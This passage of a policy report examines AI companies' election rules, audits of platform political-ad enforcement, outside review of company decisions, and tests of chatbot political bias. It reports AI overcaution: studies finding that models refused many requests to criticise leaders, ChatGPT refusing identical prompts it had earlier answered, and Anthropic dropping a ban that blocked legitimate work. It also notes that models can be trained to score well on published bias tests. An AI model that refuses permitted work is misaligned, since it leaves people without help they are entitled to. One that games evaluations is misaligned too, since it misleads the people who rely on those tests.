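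The largest withdrawal was in the European Union, where Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads before a new regulation on them took full effect on 10 October 2025. Google had announced its decision in November 2024, and Meta followed in July 2025. The regulation requires each ad to carry a label with the sponsor, the price and the election concerned. It allows targeting with personal data only if people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use, and it prohibits profiling by sensitive traits such as religion or political opinion. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual turnover. Both companies complained of legal uncertainty, and Google also objected that the regulation's definition of political advertising covers attempts to influence legislation as well as votes.

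The EU set out to make political ads transparent, and the two biggest platforms responded by no longer running them there. AI companies facing a demanding duty of balance or equal access could likewise decide to bar campaign uses, especially since campaigns bring them so little revenue.

### Limits on targeting leave the platform to choose

Google's compromise assumes that if campaigns can't pick narrow audiences, more people will see their ads. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested what happens after a campaign has picked its audience. They spent $13,700 on Facebook ads, giving rival messages the same audience, budget and timing. Facebook's software still decided which members of the audience saw which ad. Registered Democrats made up more than 65% of the people shown ads with Democratic content, under 40% of those shown ads with Republican content, and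 47% of those shown neutral political ads.

The researchers then aimed ads for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump at conservative users. On the first day, the Sanders ad reached 4,772 people and the Trump ad reached 7,588. Facebook charged $15.39 per thousand views for the Sanders ad and $10.98 for the Trump ad, so the less welcome ad cost 40% more. Among liberal users, the Sanders ad had the advantage.

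Users' reactions can't fully explain the gap. In another test, everyone saw the same neutral ad, but the researchers made Facebook's software treat it as if it linked to one candidate's website, and the skew remained. The skew did not appear when they targeted people who had donated to campaigns. They could also measure only their own ads, so real campaigns may have had different results.

This skew makes it harder for both parties to persuade the other side's voters, and it is worst for advertisers with small budgets. Ali and colleagues conclude that campaigns that target broadly may give the platform more influence over who sees their ads. So restricting customers' choices does not make a company neutral, because its own software then decides for them.

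### Telling political ads from the rest

A full ban avoids that problem, but whoever enforces it has to recognise what it covers. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) measured how well Facebook recognised political ads. Facebook requires advertisers to declare their political ads, and uses software and human reviewers to catch the ones they don't declare. Between July 2020 and February 2021, the researchers collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages that had run at least one political ad. They then examined undeclared ads that had passed Facebook's initial review and started running.

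| What happened to the ad within 14 days | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Facebook took it down, and it was political | 32,487 |
| Facebook took it down, but it was not political | 40,191 |
| Facebook missed it, though a clearly political advertiser had placed it | 116,963 |

Facebook was right in about 45% of its takedowns, and it caught about 22% of the political ads that it should have caught at this stage. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes an ad, wrongly labelled political, that invited people in Las Vegas to shop for a new Ford.

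The estimate is uncertain because it applies an American error rate to the whole world. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of 300 American takedowns and judged 55% of them mistaken, but they could not agree on another 23%, even with Facebook's definition. The table also leaves out the ads that Facebook stopped before they ran, so Facebook's whole system did better than the later checks that the table covers. Facebook counted 3.3 million such submissions aimed at the United States before the election.

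An earlier test found far fewer mistakes. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias and colleagues (2021) had six people try to place 238 ads on Facebook before the 2018 midterms. The ads were unrelated to the election, such as notices about parks and parades, and Facebook wrongly blocked ten of them. Google blocked none of the ads the team tried there, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Google was more accurate or wasn't enforcing its rule.

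Facebook's pause on political ads after the 2020 election is the best evidence on how a ban works in practice. Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 pages that had declared all their ads as political before the vote and then ran 71,426 undeclared ads during the pause. Five of these advertisers were among the 75 with the most takedowns overall, and Facebook caught only 3% of the ads those five ran after the election. Some of the undeclared ads may not have been political, but the advertisers' histories suggest that most were, so advertisers who obeyed the pause lost their audience to those who kept running political ads.

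AI companies have a harder job enforcing their election rules than Facebook had. Most political advertisers on Facebook declared themselves, and the company could see each ad and how widely it spread. OpenAI's rule depends on scale, but when a user asks ChatGPT for a friendly email about a school levy, the company can't tell whether it will go to five neighbours or fifty thousand voters, since mass distribution mostly happens outside ChatGPT.

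### Who loses under a neutral ban

Even a perfectly enforced ban can affect campaigns unequally, because they differ in what they can use instead. Washington State University's *Facebook political ads more partisan, less negative than TV* (2020) summarises a study by the political scientist Travis Ridout and his co-authors, who compared the television and Facebook advertising of nearly 7,300 candidates in the 2018 federal and state races. More than four fifths of the candidates advertised only on Facebook. Among those running for state legislatures, fewer than 10% bought television time but about 40% bought Facebook ads, and challengers were more likely than incumbents to buy them. Overall, candidates still spent about ten times as much on television as on Facebook.

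If Facebook had banned political ads that year, a typical Senate candidate would have lost a small part of her advertising, while most of these state candidates would have lost all of theirs. The study measures who relied on the ads, not whether the ads won votes, so the damage to challengers could have been slight. But it's fairly clear that a ban would have favored incumbents, who need advertising less because they already have name recognition, press coverage and lists of supporters.

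The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a campaign that can't use a chatbot for its emails hires a writer at $6,000 a month for five months. The $30,000 total is 1% of a $3 million budget but 30% of a $100,000 one. The richer campaign can afford the writer, but the poorer one probably sends fewer emails or has the candidate write them late at night.

AI may not be mainly a tool for poor candidates, and a ban on AI video would mostly have inconvenienced campaigns that could afford a film crew. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. The group found $137 million of spending on 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026. That averages over $600,000 a video, which no candidate for a state legislature is likely to spend.

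A strict ban would also have inconvenienced Republicans much more than Democrats. Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81% of the videos and 88% of the money. Ridout, who helps run the project, attributes this to Republican voters' warmer view of the technology. Democrats have been more cautious about AI in general, and the Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though not Gemini, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Lifting a ban would likewise help Republicans more, so neither choice is neutral in effect, though the balance could shift by the next election if Democrats catch up.

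Supporters of abstention can fairly answer that every policy affects campaigns unequally, even one of helping everyone, since a well-staffed campaign will get more out of the same chatbot. With a ban, the company can say that it did not choose which campaigns benefit. That assurance has some value when people suspect the company's motives, but it is weaker than the claim that a company can't favour any campaign if it helps none of them.

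### How AI companies' own bans have fared

OpenAI's early rules prohibited high-volume campaign material and messages aimed at particular demographic groups. In April 2023 the company said it was developing a classifier to flag bulk requests for campaign material. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, the Washington Post found that August that ChatGPT would still write targeted messages, such as one urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump. In a separate test, the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary paid account to produce personalised campaign ads in about five minutes.

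In January 2024, OpenAI acted for the first time against the use of its technology in a campaign, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*. Phillips was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination, and a super PAC supporting him had commissioned Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Phillips in conversations with voters. OpenAI banned Delphi, the start-up that built it. The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* reported that the super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model. In June, OpenAI also cut off a man in Cheyenne, Wyoming, who had entered a chatbot in the race for mayor, according to Live Science's *OpenAI shuts down AI agent that was 'running for mayor' in Wyoming*.

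Both projects had sought publicity. Reporters hear more about such cases, so OpenAI may have closed other accounts that nobody wrote about. Still, a chatbot that bears a candidate's name is much easier for a company to find than a staffer who drafts texts on a personal account. When OpenAI announced its 2024 election rules, a reporter told Connecticut Public (2024) that the company could presumably block people who signed up with a campaign's email address. The reporter added that it would be difficult to prove someone had used a chatbot, particularly in local races.

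Enforcement was still erratic in 2026. The Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). Two of them said in their official filings that they used the subscription for advertising. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran, but by September it refused the same prompt. It also wrote an email soliciting donations for a named candidate, then declined an identical request later that day. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that by the last week of the campaign OpenAI had a "war room" watching for breaches of its terms.

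A ban that is enforced inconsistently creates its own unfairness. Two rival campaigns can send the same request and get opposite results, even if no one at OpenAI has made a political judgment. Campaigns that obey the policy go without the tool, while others keep trying until it works. This may look more biased than having no ban, because each side can produce a screenshot of its own refusal.

Anthropic gave up its blanket ban in 2025 because users complained about the legitimate work it blocked. The company said it had first thought the ban appropriate "given the unknown risks of AI-generated content", and that it still took those risks seriously. It did not report that the risks had turned out to be small, or that the ban had failed to contain them. Its decision is therefore better evidence that a broad ban blocks legitimate work than of how much harm such a ban prevents.

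### Where campaigning ends and political speech begins

Refusing political ads is the easier way to abstain, and OpenAI did so throughout the 2026 midterms. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bar advertisers on ChatGPT from arguing for or against a candidate, a public policy or one side of a contested social issue, and from urging people to vote. Government bodies may not buy even a public service announcement. The company mostly avoids Facebook's detection problem because a political advertiser would have to disguise its ad as one from the few categories OpenAI accepts, such as household goods and travel, and OpenAI reviews each ad and its linked page before the ad runs.

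No such list would work for writing, since campaigns use the same sentences as everyone else. Issue advocacy, for example, is hard to separate from lobbying. In 2023 FiscalNote, a Washington company, announced that it would use ChatGPT in the lobbying industry, which OpenAI's rules did not allow. Semafor reported that after OpenAI intervened, FiscalNote replaced the passage with a note limiting the use to "grassroots advocacy campaigns". But the same letter asking a senator to support a bill may be lobbying when a trade association's staff send it and grassroots advocacy when its members do, and a well-funded association can arrange either.

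A union newsletter is also hard to classify. Suppose a teachers' union asks ChatGPT to write its October issue for 8,000 members, with a report on contract talks, a notice about the picnic and a paragraph on how two candidates voted on school funding. The issue endorses neither candidate, but every reader will know which one the union prefers. OpenAI's ban covers implied advocacy in bulk, so the paragraph may break it. If OpenAI allows the paragraph, it should also let an employer tell 8,000 workers how a ballot measure on the minimum wage would affect their jobs. Someone at OpenAI then has to compare the two paragraphs for slant, though a bright-line rule was supposed to avoid such judgments.

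A ban on campaigning might block satire that a ban on deception would allow as long as the audience gets the joke. The purpose of satire may be to make a candidate look ridiculous to as many people as possible. A comedian's mock speech by a real senator, for example, is mass-distributed content against a candidate. In the Texas Senate race, an ad by the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. Paxton's supporters could call this a caricature, but Talarico called it lying. OpenAI partly addresses the problem for images by turning requests for pictures of election interference into cartoons, to leave room for social commentary without producing anything that looks like evidence.

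Most requests are easy to classify, so a defender of the ban can accept some arbitrary decisions about borderline ones. Even the clear cases can produce odd results, though. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson complained to the Post that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post about it.

A company could draw a clearer line by judging the customer instead of the text, and refusing only registered candidates and parties. Checking a registration takes no political judgment. But super PACs, unions and companies could then use a tool that candidates could not. Consultants already expect campaigns to leave AI-made material to super PACs as an election approaches, much as campaigns do with negative ads.

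### Time to adapt

Defenders of abstention also argue that, even if the line is imperfect, it is better to be too strict while people are still learning what AI persuasion can do, because a company can lift a ban at any time but nobody can rerun an election. OpenAI has given this reason from the start. It told customers in its early policy that it would not allow campaign applications "until we know more" about personalised persuasion, and The Daily Beast described the January 2024 rules as a ban pending further research. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its 2026 limits, which was to allow time to adapt.

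Some of that adapting has happened. More than 30 US states have passed laws on deepfakes in campaigns, and researchers have run experiments on how far chatbots can change votes. A pause to let such work catch up with the technology is reasonable, and losing AI help with campaign emails is a small sacrifice.

One company's pause, however, doesn't stop anyone else. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 57% of consultants reported using AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier, though mostly for internal tasks. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) quotes a vendor offering campaigns "a trained AI employee that can go back and forth" with voters about police reform or taxes. OpenAI bans that use of its products, but a campaign can build the same thing on Claude or an open-weight model. OpenAI's restraint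 may give society some time to adapt, but much less than a rule binding every company would.

A delay also needs a way to end. OpenAI has not published what evidence would lead it to lift the ban on scaled campaign messaging, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban is a temporary precaution or a permanent policy. A company that wanted to rely on this argument could name the studies it was waiting for and set a date between elections to review the ban, so that no campaign gains or loses a tool in the middle of a race. OpenAI originally refused political ads for "this cycle", but the policy it updated on 20 November 2026, more than two weeks after the vote, still excludes them.

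## The case for independent review

OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping its restrictions after the election, but outsiders can't examine those reasons or check whether the company enforced the restrictions equally against both parties. Supporters of independent review would let companies keep writing the rules, but they argue that nobody should judge their own fairness. An AI company has a commercial reason to find itself fair, and the government has an electoral reason to find the company unfair whenever a chatbot's answers hurt the ruling party. Supporters therefore want an outside body to inspect the election rules, the company's enforcement of them, and the model's answers to voters.

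Independent review is compatible with the other four positions. A reviewer could check whether OpenAI applies its ban on scaled campaign messaging evenly, or whether two rival campaigns got the same terms from Anthropic. The value of a review depends on what the reviewer can see and what the company must do afterwards. Facebook (now Meta) has tried two kinds of outside review that differed greatly in both respects.

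### Jon Kyl's review of Facebook

In 2018 Facebook hired Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, and his law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate complaints that it was biased against conservatives. According to Kyl's *Covington Interim Report* (2019), the team interviewed about 133 conservative organisations, individuals and lawmakers. Kyl chose whom to interview and was free to reach his own conclusions, but Facebook decided what to do about them. He doesn't mention having access to Facebook's removal records, ranking software or internal messages. He could therefore report that many interviewees thought Facebook took down conservative posts more often than liberal ones, but he could not determine whether it did.

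The interviews uncovered one clear case of unequal effect. Facebook's ban on shocking advertisements covered any picture of medical tubes attached to a body, so the company had rejected anti-abortion groups' ads about babies who survived premature birth. Facebook then narrowed the ban to pictures of visible pain, distress, blood or bruising. The interviewers could find this problem without internal data because the advertisers knew which ads Facebook had rejected and why.

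Interviewees also told Kyl that slow approval hurt campaign ads, which are often urgent, and that small organisations struggled to get an appeal heard unless they knew someone at Facebook. These complaints would be familiar to a campaign that depends on an AI company. Facebook introduced appeals for most kinds of removed posts and hired staff to work with outside groups, including conservative ones.

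Kyl's review satisfied almost nobody. In the *Senator Josh Hawley Statement on Facebook's Conservative Bias Audit* (2019), the Missouri Republican called it "a smokescreen disguised as a solution" and demanded that a trusted third party get access to Facebook's algorithm and key documents. On the left, MediaJustice objected that Kyl gave no evidence of actual bias against conservatives. Kyl himself thought Facebook might never be able to do enough to satisfy its critics on the right, according to The Washington Times (2019). Hawley and MediaJustice disagreed about whether Facebook was biased, but both saw that a collection of complaints couldn't settle the question, and choosing a Republican reviewer didn't make up for that weakness, even among Republicans.

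### Meta's Oversight Board

While Kyl was still at work, Facebook announced a permanent body to review its hardest decisions about posts, and later promised that its members would hold a range of views. That body, the Oversight Board, now has 20 members and covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Meta and the first co-chairs recruited the Oversight Board's original members. Under the Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), members now vote on new candidates, and the managers of the company that runs the Board formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and the Board can remove them only for breaking its code of conduct. Meta funds the Board through a trust and can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. But Meta also appoints the trustees, and Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* argued that the Board's credibility also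 depends on the trust's independence.

Meta must obey the Board's decisions on individual posts. It must also respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations, but it doesn't have to adopt them. The Board can't review private messages, which are the closest thing on Meta's services to a conversation with a chatbot.

The Oversight Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump. Facebook blocked him from posting on 6 January 2021, during the attack on the Capitol, made the block indefinite the next day, and two weeks later asked the Board whether it had been right. In *Former President Trump's suspension*, the Board found that Trump had praised people engaged in violence and that Facebook was justified in suspending him. It rejected the indefinite penalty because Facebook's rules did not provide for one and set no test for ending it. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty.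 In *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts*, Clegg (2021) welcomed, on Facebook's behalf, the finding that the suspension was justified. A month after the ruling, Facebook set the suspension at two years.

The Board thus made a powerful company replace an improvised punishment with a defined one. However, the review took about fifteen weeks, and Facebook controlled much of the evidence. The Board asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. For example, it would not explain how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

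The Oversight Board's record on elections is mixed. According to the Board, Meta repeatedly left up a Brazilian general's speech around the time of the January 2023 riots in Brasília, then removed it after the Board shortlisted the case. So the prospect of review can change a decision before any ruling. Two weeks before the 2024 US election, the Board overturned Meta's original decision to remove a satirical image of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz (Oversight Board, 2024) and warned Meta against removing too much political speech (GigaLaw, *Meta Oversight Board Voices 'Serious Concerns' About Election Moderation*, 2024). The Board also listed earlier recommendations that Meta had declined after assessing their feasibility, and argued that fully implementing such recommendations would reduce enforcement errors.

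Two weeks before the 2026 midterms, the Oversight Board criticised Meta again, this time for removing content linked to the anti-Trump "No Kings" movement and to Brazil's election. Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics suspected suppression (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). A reviewer would need to see Meta's records to find out which explanation is right.

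The Board's future is also uncertain. Meta committed $130 million at the launch, $150 million in 2022, and at least $30 million a year from 2024, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. In May 2026, co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would fund the Board's work through 2028. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported budget cuts, a slowdown in the cases Meta refers, and talk of ending funding after 2028. Meta can't take back what it has paid into the trust, but the trust doesn't oblige it to pay more. The cuts don't seem to have made the Board timid. In September 2026 it criticized Meta's rules on deepfakes, as Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

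### Outside reviewers for AI

The Oversight Board has sought to work with AI companies, but Meta has not moved the idea forward, according to Quartz (2026). For the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers nevertheless tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI by asking them to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that allow such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it, even though the researchers connected from Australia. Some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Trump or King Charles.

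The study used few prompts and did not compare political parties. The Board also couldn't tell whether the training data, the companies' deliberate choices or something else caused the difference, because it saw only the outputs. Still, an outsider could put matching questions about rival candidates to a chatbot in the same way, without the company's permission. But outsiders usually learn of a suspension only if the company or the customer talks about it, so a reviewer needs much more cooperation to check how a company enforces its usage policy than to check its model's answers.

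Anthropic has used outside experts in past election testing. The possible subjects included "political parity across issues and candidates", but Anthropic chose the policy areas to test. In April 2026 it announced a broader review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. Its partners are The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University; the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right technology think tank; and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in AI. In its announcement, Anthropic did not say what records they could see, who was paying them, or whether it would have to act on their findings. The three groups don't appear to have published any results by early December 2026, a month after the midterms.

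The Future of Free Speech, one of the three, had already studied political refusals. It found in 2024 that chatbots refused right-of-centre requests more often than left-of-centre ones, and in 2025 that refusals had fallen overall. When the organization presented the 2025 study, which tested eight chatbots, one of its senior researchers argued that "debates about partisan bias miss the bigger story" of whether AI gives people access to competing views. A review focused on that question could be valuable and still not show a campaign whether Anthropic treats the parties alike.

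The choice of reviewers drew a partisan complaint within two weeks. Lucas (2026) listed the groups' progressive donors in *AI Claims Political Neutrality—but 'Election Safeguards' Partners Are Flush With Left-Leaning Cash*, an article for The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. The complaint is weak against the Foundation for American Innovation, which also gets large grants from conservative foundations and told Lucas that no funder supplies more than 10% of its revenue. It is stronger against the Collective Intelligence Project, whose advisers include a former head of the progressive group MoveOn and a Democratic Party fundraiser. Two of that group's donors, the Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, also bought shares in Anthropic in or around 2024. This is a financial conflict of interest whatever the donors' politics, and adding a conservative reviewer would not remove it. Anthropic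 replied that it works with institutions from across the political spectrum.

### Designing a review

The first decision in setting up a review is who sits on it. The Federal Election Commission is the obvious American model for a panel balanced by party. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most decisions need four votes. When the commission's Democrats and Republicans unanimously dismissed the complaint about Gmail's spam filter, their decision was more persuasive than Google's own denial. But a party-balanced panel has no natural place for independents or minor parties, and its members may know little about classifiers. A panel of experts would understand the technology better, but the public would have to trust whoever chose them. A compromise would be to appoint members from both parties and give them a shared technical staff.

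Reviewers can examine individual decisions, statistics or both. Statistics alone may not reveal much about suspensions, because there may be so few. Suppose a company suspends twelve campaigns, eight Republican and four Democratic, and each party has the same number of campaigns using its AI. Even if the company treated everyone alike, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time. With 80 Republican and 40 Democratic suspensions, the probability would be below one in a thousand. The company might still have applied its rules evenly if Republican campaigns had broken them more often, so the reviewers would have to read a sample of cases from each side, ideally without knowing which party each came from.

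If companies published enforcement counts, outsiders could do some of this review. In the Trump case, the Oversight Board recommended that Facebook publish the number of accounts it restricts, by region and country. An AI company could publish the number of election-related warnings, suspensions and successful appeals, by party and by the rule involved. Small counts could reveal which campaign was involved, so the company might have to group races together or wait until after the vote.

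Reviewers could also enforce advance notice of rule changes and a freeze on changes close to an election. A freeze for the last 60 days before the 2026 midterms would have started on 4 September. Anthropic announced its latest rules during that period but applied them only after the vote, which seems right. A freeze needs an exception for emergencies, such as a new method of impersonating election officials. The Oversight Board suggested a suitable safeguard when it told Facebook to write a policy for crises and to review any crisis measure within a fixed time.

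Freezing the model itself would be harder, because the company must be able to correct a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling hours. A freeze on published rules would also not cover changes in enforcement. In September, for example, ChatGPT refused a fundraising prompt that it had answered in the summer.

### Ten days before the vote

Suppose Anthropic suspends a Senate campaign's account ten days before the 2026 midterms because a classifier flagged some of its text messages for concealing that a machine wrote them. The campaign replies that its staff edited and sent every message, and that it believes its opponent does the same without being penalized.

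If an appeals body accepted the case that day and worked at the Oversight Board's various speeds, the campaign would get a ruling on these dates:

| Procedure | Time allowed or taken | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard review | Up to 90 days to select the case, then a target of 90 to decide it | By about 22 April 2027 |
| Expedited review, at the limit | 30 days | 23 November |
| Expedited review, at the speed of two cases from Venezuela in 2024 | About two weeks | 7 November |
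| Expedited review, at its fastest | 48 hours | 26 October |

Only the Oversight Board's fastest procedure, which it designed in 2023 to produce a decision in as little as 48 hours, would help a suspended campaign. Del Valle's *Meta Oversight Board okays calls for violence against Venezuelan 'colectivos'* reports that the Venezuelan cases were about posts on political violence after a disputed presidential election, so the Board was treating them as urgent, and it still took two weeks. But a case can use the fastest procedure only if Meta refers the case or consents. If Anthropic copied that arrangement, Anthropic would decide whether a campaign it had suspended could have a quick hearing.

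In a workable system, the campaign would have a right to appeal. On Saturday the company would hand over the flagged messages and name the rule it applied. On Sunday the campaign would respond, and three reviewers on call for the election season would compare the messages with earlier cases. They would rule on Monday, leaving the campaign eight days. Until the ruling, the company could let staff keep drafting speeches and retrieve their files but block anything that sends messages automatically. That would limit the damage if either side was wrong.

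A party-balanced panel could meet this timetable if its members agreed, and the public might find a unanimous ruling especially convincing. Experts might more quickly notice that the classifier had mistaken edited text for automated text. Both groups would need to see the opponent's account to test the claim about the opponent.

A statistical review would be too slow to restore the account before the election, but it could show afterward whether the suspension fitted a pattern. Counts published before October might give the campaign a reason to suspect unequal treatment, but not proof. Advance notice and a freeze would help only if the suspension was based on a new rule. Then the reviewers could overturn it by checking the rule's date, without judging the messages.

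### Objections

A voluntary reviewer has no legal force, so a company can ignore an inconvenient ruling or abolish the reviewer. The company could bind itself by writing the right of appeal into its contracts with campaigns, which could then sue if it disobeyed a ruling. No lawsuit would finish in ten days, but the prospect of damages would give the company a reason to comply. Contracts would help less with the model's answers, since a candidate whom ChatGPT describes unfairly has no contract covering what it tells voters. In those cases the reviewer could only publish its findings and rely on public pressure. Meta's response to the Oversight Board's recommendations suggests that such pressure sometimes works.

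Critics will also distrust any reviewer that the company chooses, as they distrusted Kyl and Anthropic's three partners. Several AI companies could jointly fund one review body, using a fixed formula for a four-year election cycle, so that no single company could cut off its money. For each appeal, the company and the campaign could strike names from a list of reviewers until three remained. Someone would still have to draw up the list, and whoever did could fill it with reviewers who favored one side.

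Deadlock is a problem mainly for the party-balanced panel. If a tied vote upholds a suspension, one party's members can vote together to keep the other party's campaign offline, and if a tie restores the account, they can protect their own party's campaigns regardless of their conduct. The panel therefore needs a tie-breaker whom both parties accept before the election season starts, when neither knows whose campaign will need the vote. If the parties can't agree on anyone, an expert panel is probably the better choice.

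Privacy limits what any reviewer can see. A suspended campaign can consent to a search of its own account, but its opponent has good reason to refuse, since the opponent's prompts may reveal its strategy. The company could remove names and places from the opponent's flagged messages before giving them to the reviewers, although a political professional might still recognise the race. Reviewers can often use aggregate data to study broader patterns. On its *Societal Impacts* page, Anthropic already offers outside researchers a dataset on how people use Claude. Reviewers can also check the model's answers by writing their own questions, without reading voters' conversations.

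## Can political bias be measured well enough to enforce a rule?

A reviewer who asks a chatbot matching questions about two candidates still has to decide whether the answers are equally good. Two of the five positions depend on that decision. A duty of balance penalises a company for slanted answers, so a regulator needs a measure of bias that would hold up in court. Independent reviewers can be less precise, but they need a method that both parties would accept before seeing the result. Equal access and abstention mostly concern what a company permits, though someone still has to check that it enforces its rules evenly. If nobody can measure bias reliably, the case for company discretion is much stronger.

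In *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall points out that the Trump administration demanded AI "free from ideological bias" without explaining how to define or measure bias. The procurement guidance that followed lets vendors evaluate themselves, so the companies' own tests matter a good deal.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 contested topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help for opposite sides, such as a case for the Democrats' health policy and a case for the Republicans'. The pairs cover nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and summaries of research.

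Another AI model, the *grader*, reads both answers and judges three things:

- *Even-handedness:* whether the two answers are equally good. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- *Opposing perspectives:* whether the answers acknowledge the other side through caveats or counterarguments.
- *Refusals:* whether the model declined to help.

In November 2025 Anthropic published results for six models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader.

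| Model | Company | Tested with a system prompt? | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Yes | 66% |

The top four are too close to rank. With 1,350 pairs, chance could move a score of 95% by about a point either way, and Anthropic warns that results may vary more than that between runs. GPT-5's lower score is hard to interpret because Anthropic tested it without a system prompt, and the company has found that system prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness. Llama 4's score is low enough to suggest a real problem, though its exact size depends on the grader.

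Scores rose during 2026 from 95% and 96% for the spring models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, the number of failing pairs fell from about 69 to 23. The improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%.

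By October Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99% for three newer models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The automated news site could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for Anthropic's test. It ran 36 pairs of mirrored prompts on two of the models, and a judge from another company passed them on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This result is consistent with Anthropic's claim but supports it only weakly, because even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

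Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions for its political bias test, so anyone can repeat it. Any company can also train its models to do well on the test, so a regulator would need pairs of prompts that the companies had never seen.

A regulator would also want to know which side a model's failures hurt, and the headline score doesn't show this. A model that failed 5% of pairs, always to the Republicans' disadvantage, would get the same score as one that failed 5% but hurt both parties equally. Anthropic also gives every pair the same weight, so a failure on an obscure topic counts as much as one on the issue that decides an election. The test covers only one answer to one short request, while a voter may argue with a chatbot for half an hour.

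### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged from either side. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version starts from the premise that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 then grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, looking for five faults:

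1. *User invalidation:* dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
2. *User escalation:* repeating and amplifying the slant of the question.
3. *Personal political expression:* presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
4. *Asymmetric coverage:* stressing one side when the user has not asked for a one-sided answer.
5. *Political refusals:* declining a political question without a valid reason.

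Anthropic's grader compares two answers with each other, while OpenAI's compares each answer with an ideal. OpenAI's grader can therefore detect a model that lectures liberals and conservatives equally, which Anthropic's main score might miss. But OpenAI defined the ideal itself, and even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate that ideal do not score zero for bias.

The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

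OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If ChatGPT's users asked about the same mix of topics as Claude's did in September 2026, biased answers at a rate of 0.01% overall could make up 0.2% of answers on politics in general, or 2% of answers about elections if all the biased answers were about elections.

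OpenAI's test leaves out web search, which matters a great deal for questions about current candidates. In spring 2026, Anthropic asked two of its models over 600 questions about the midterms, and the models searched the web more than 90% of the time. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, the test misses much of what a voter would read about a Senate race.

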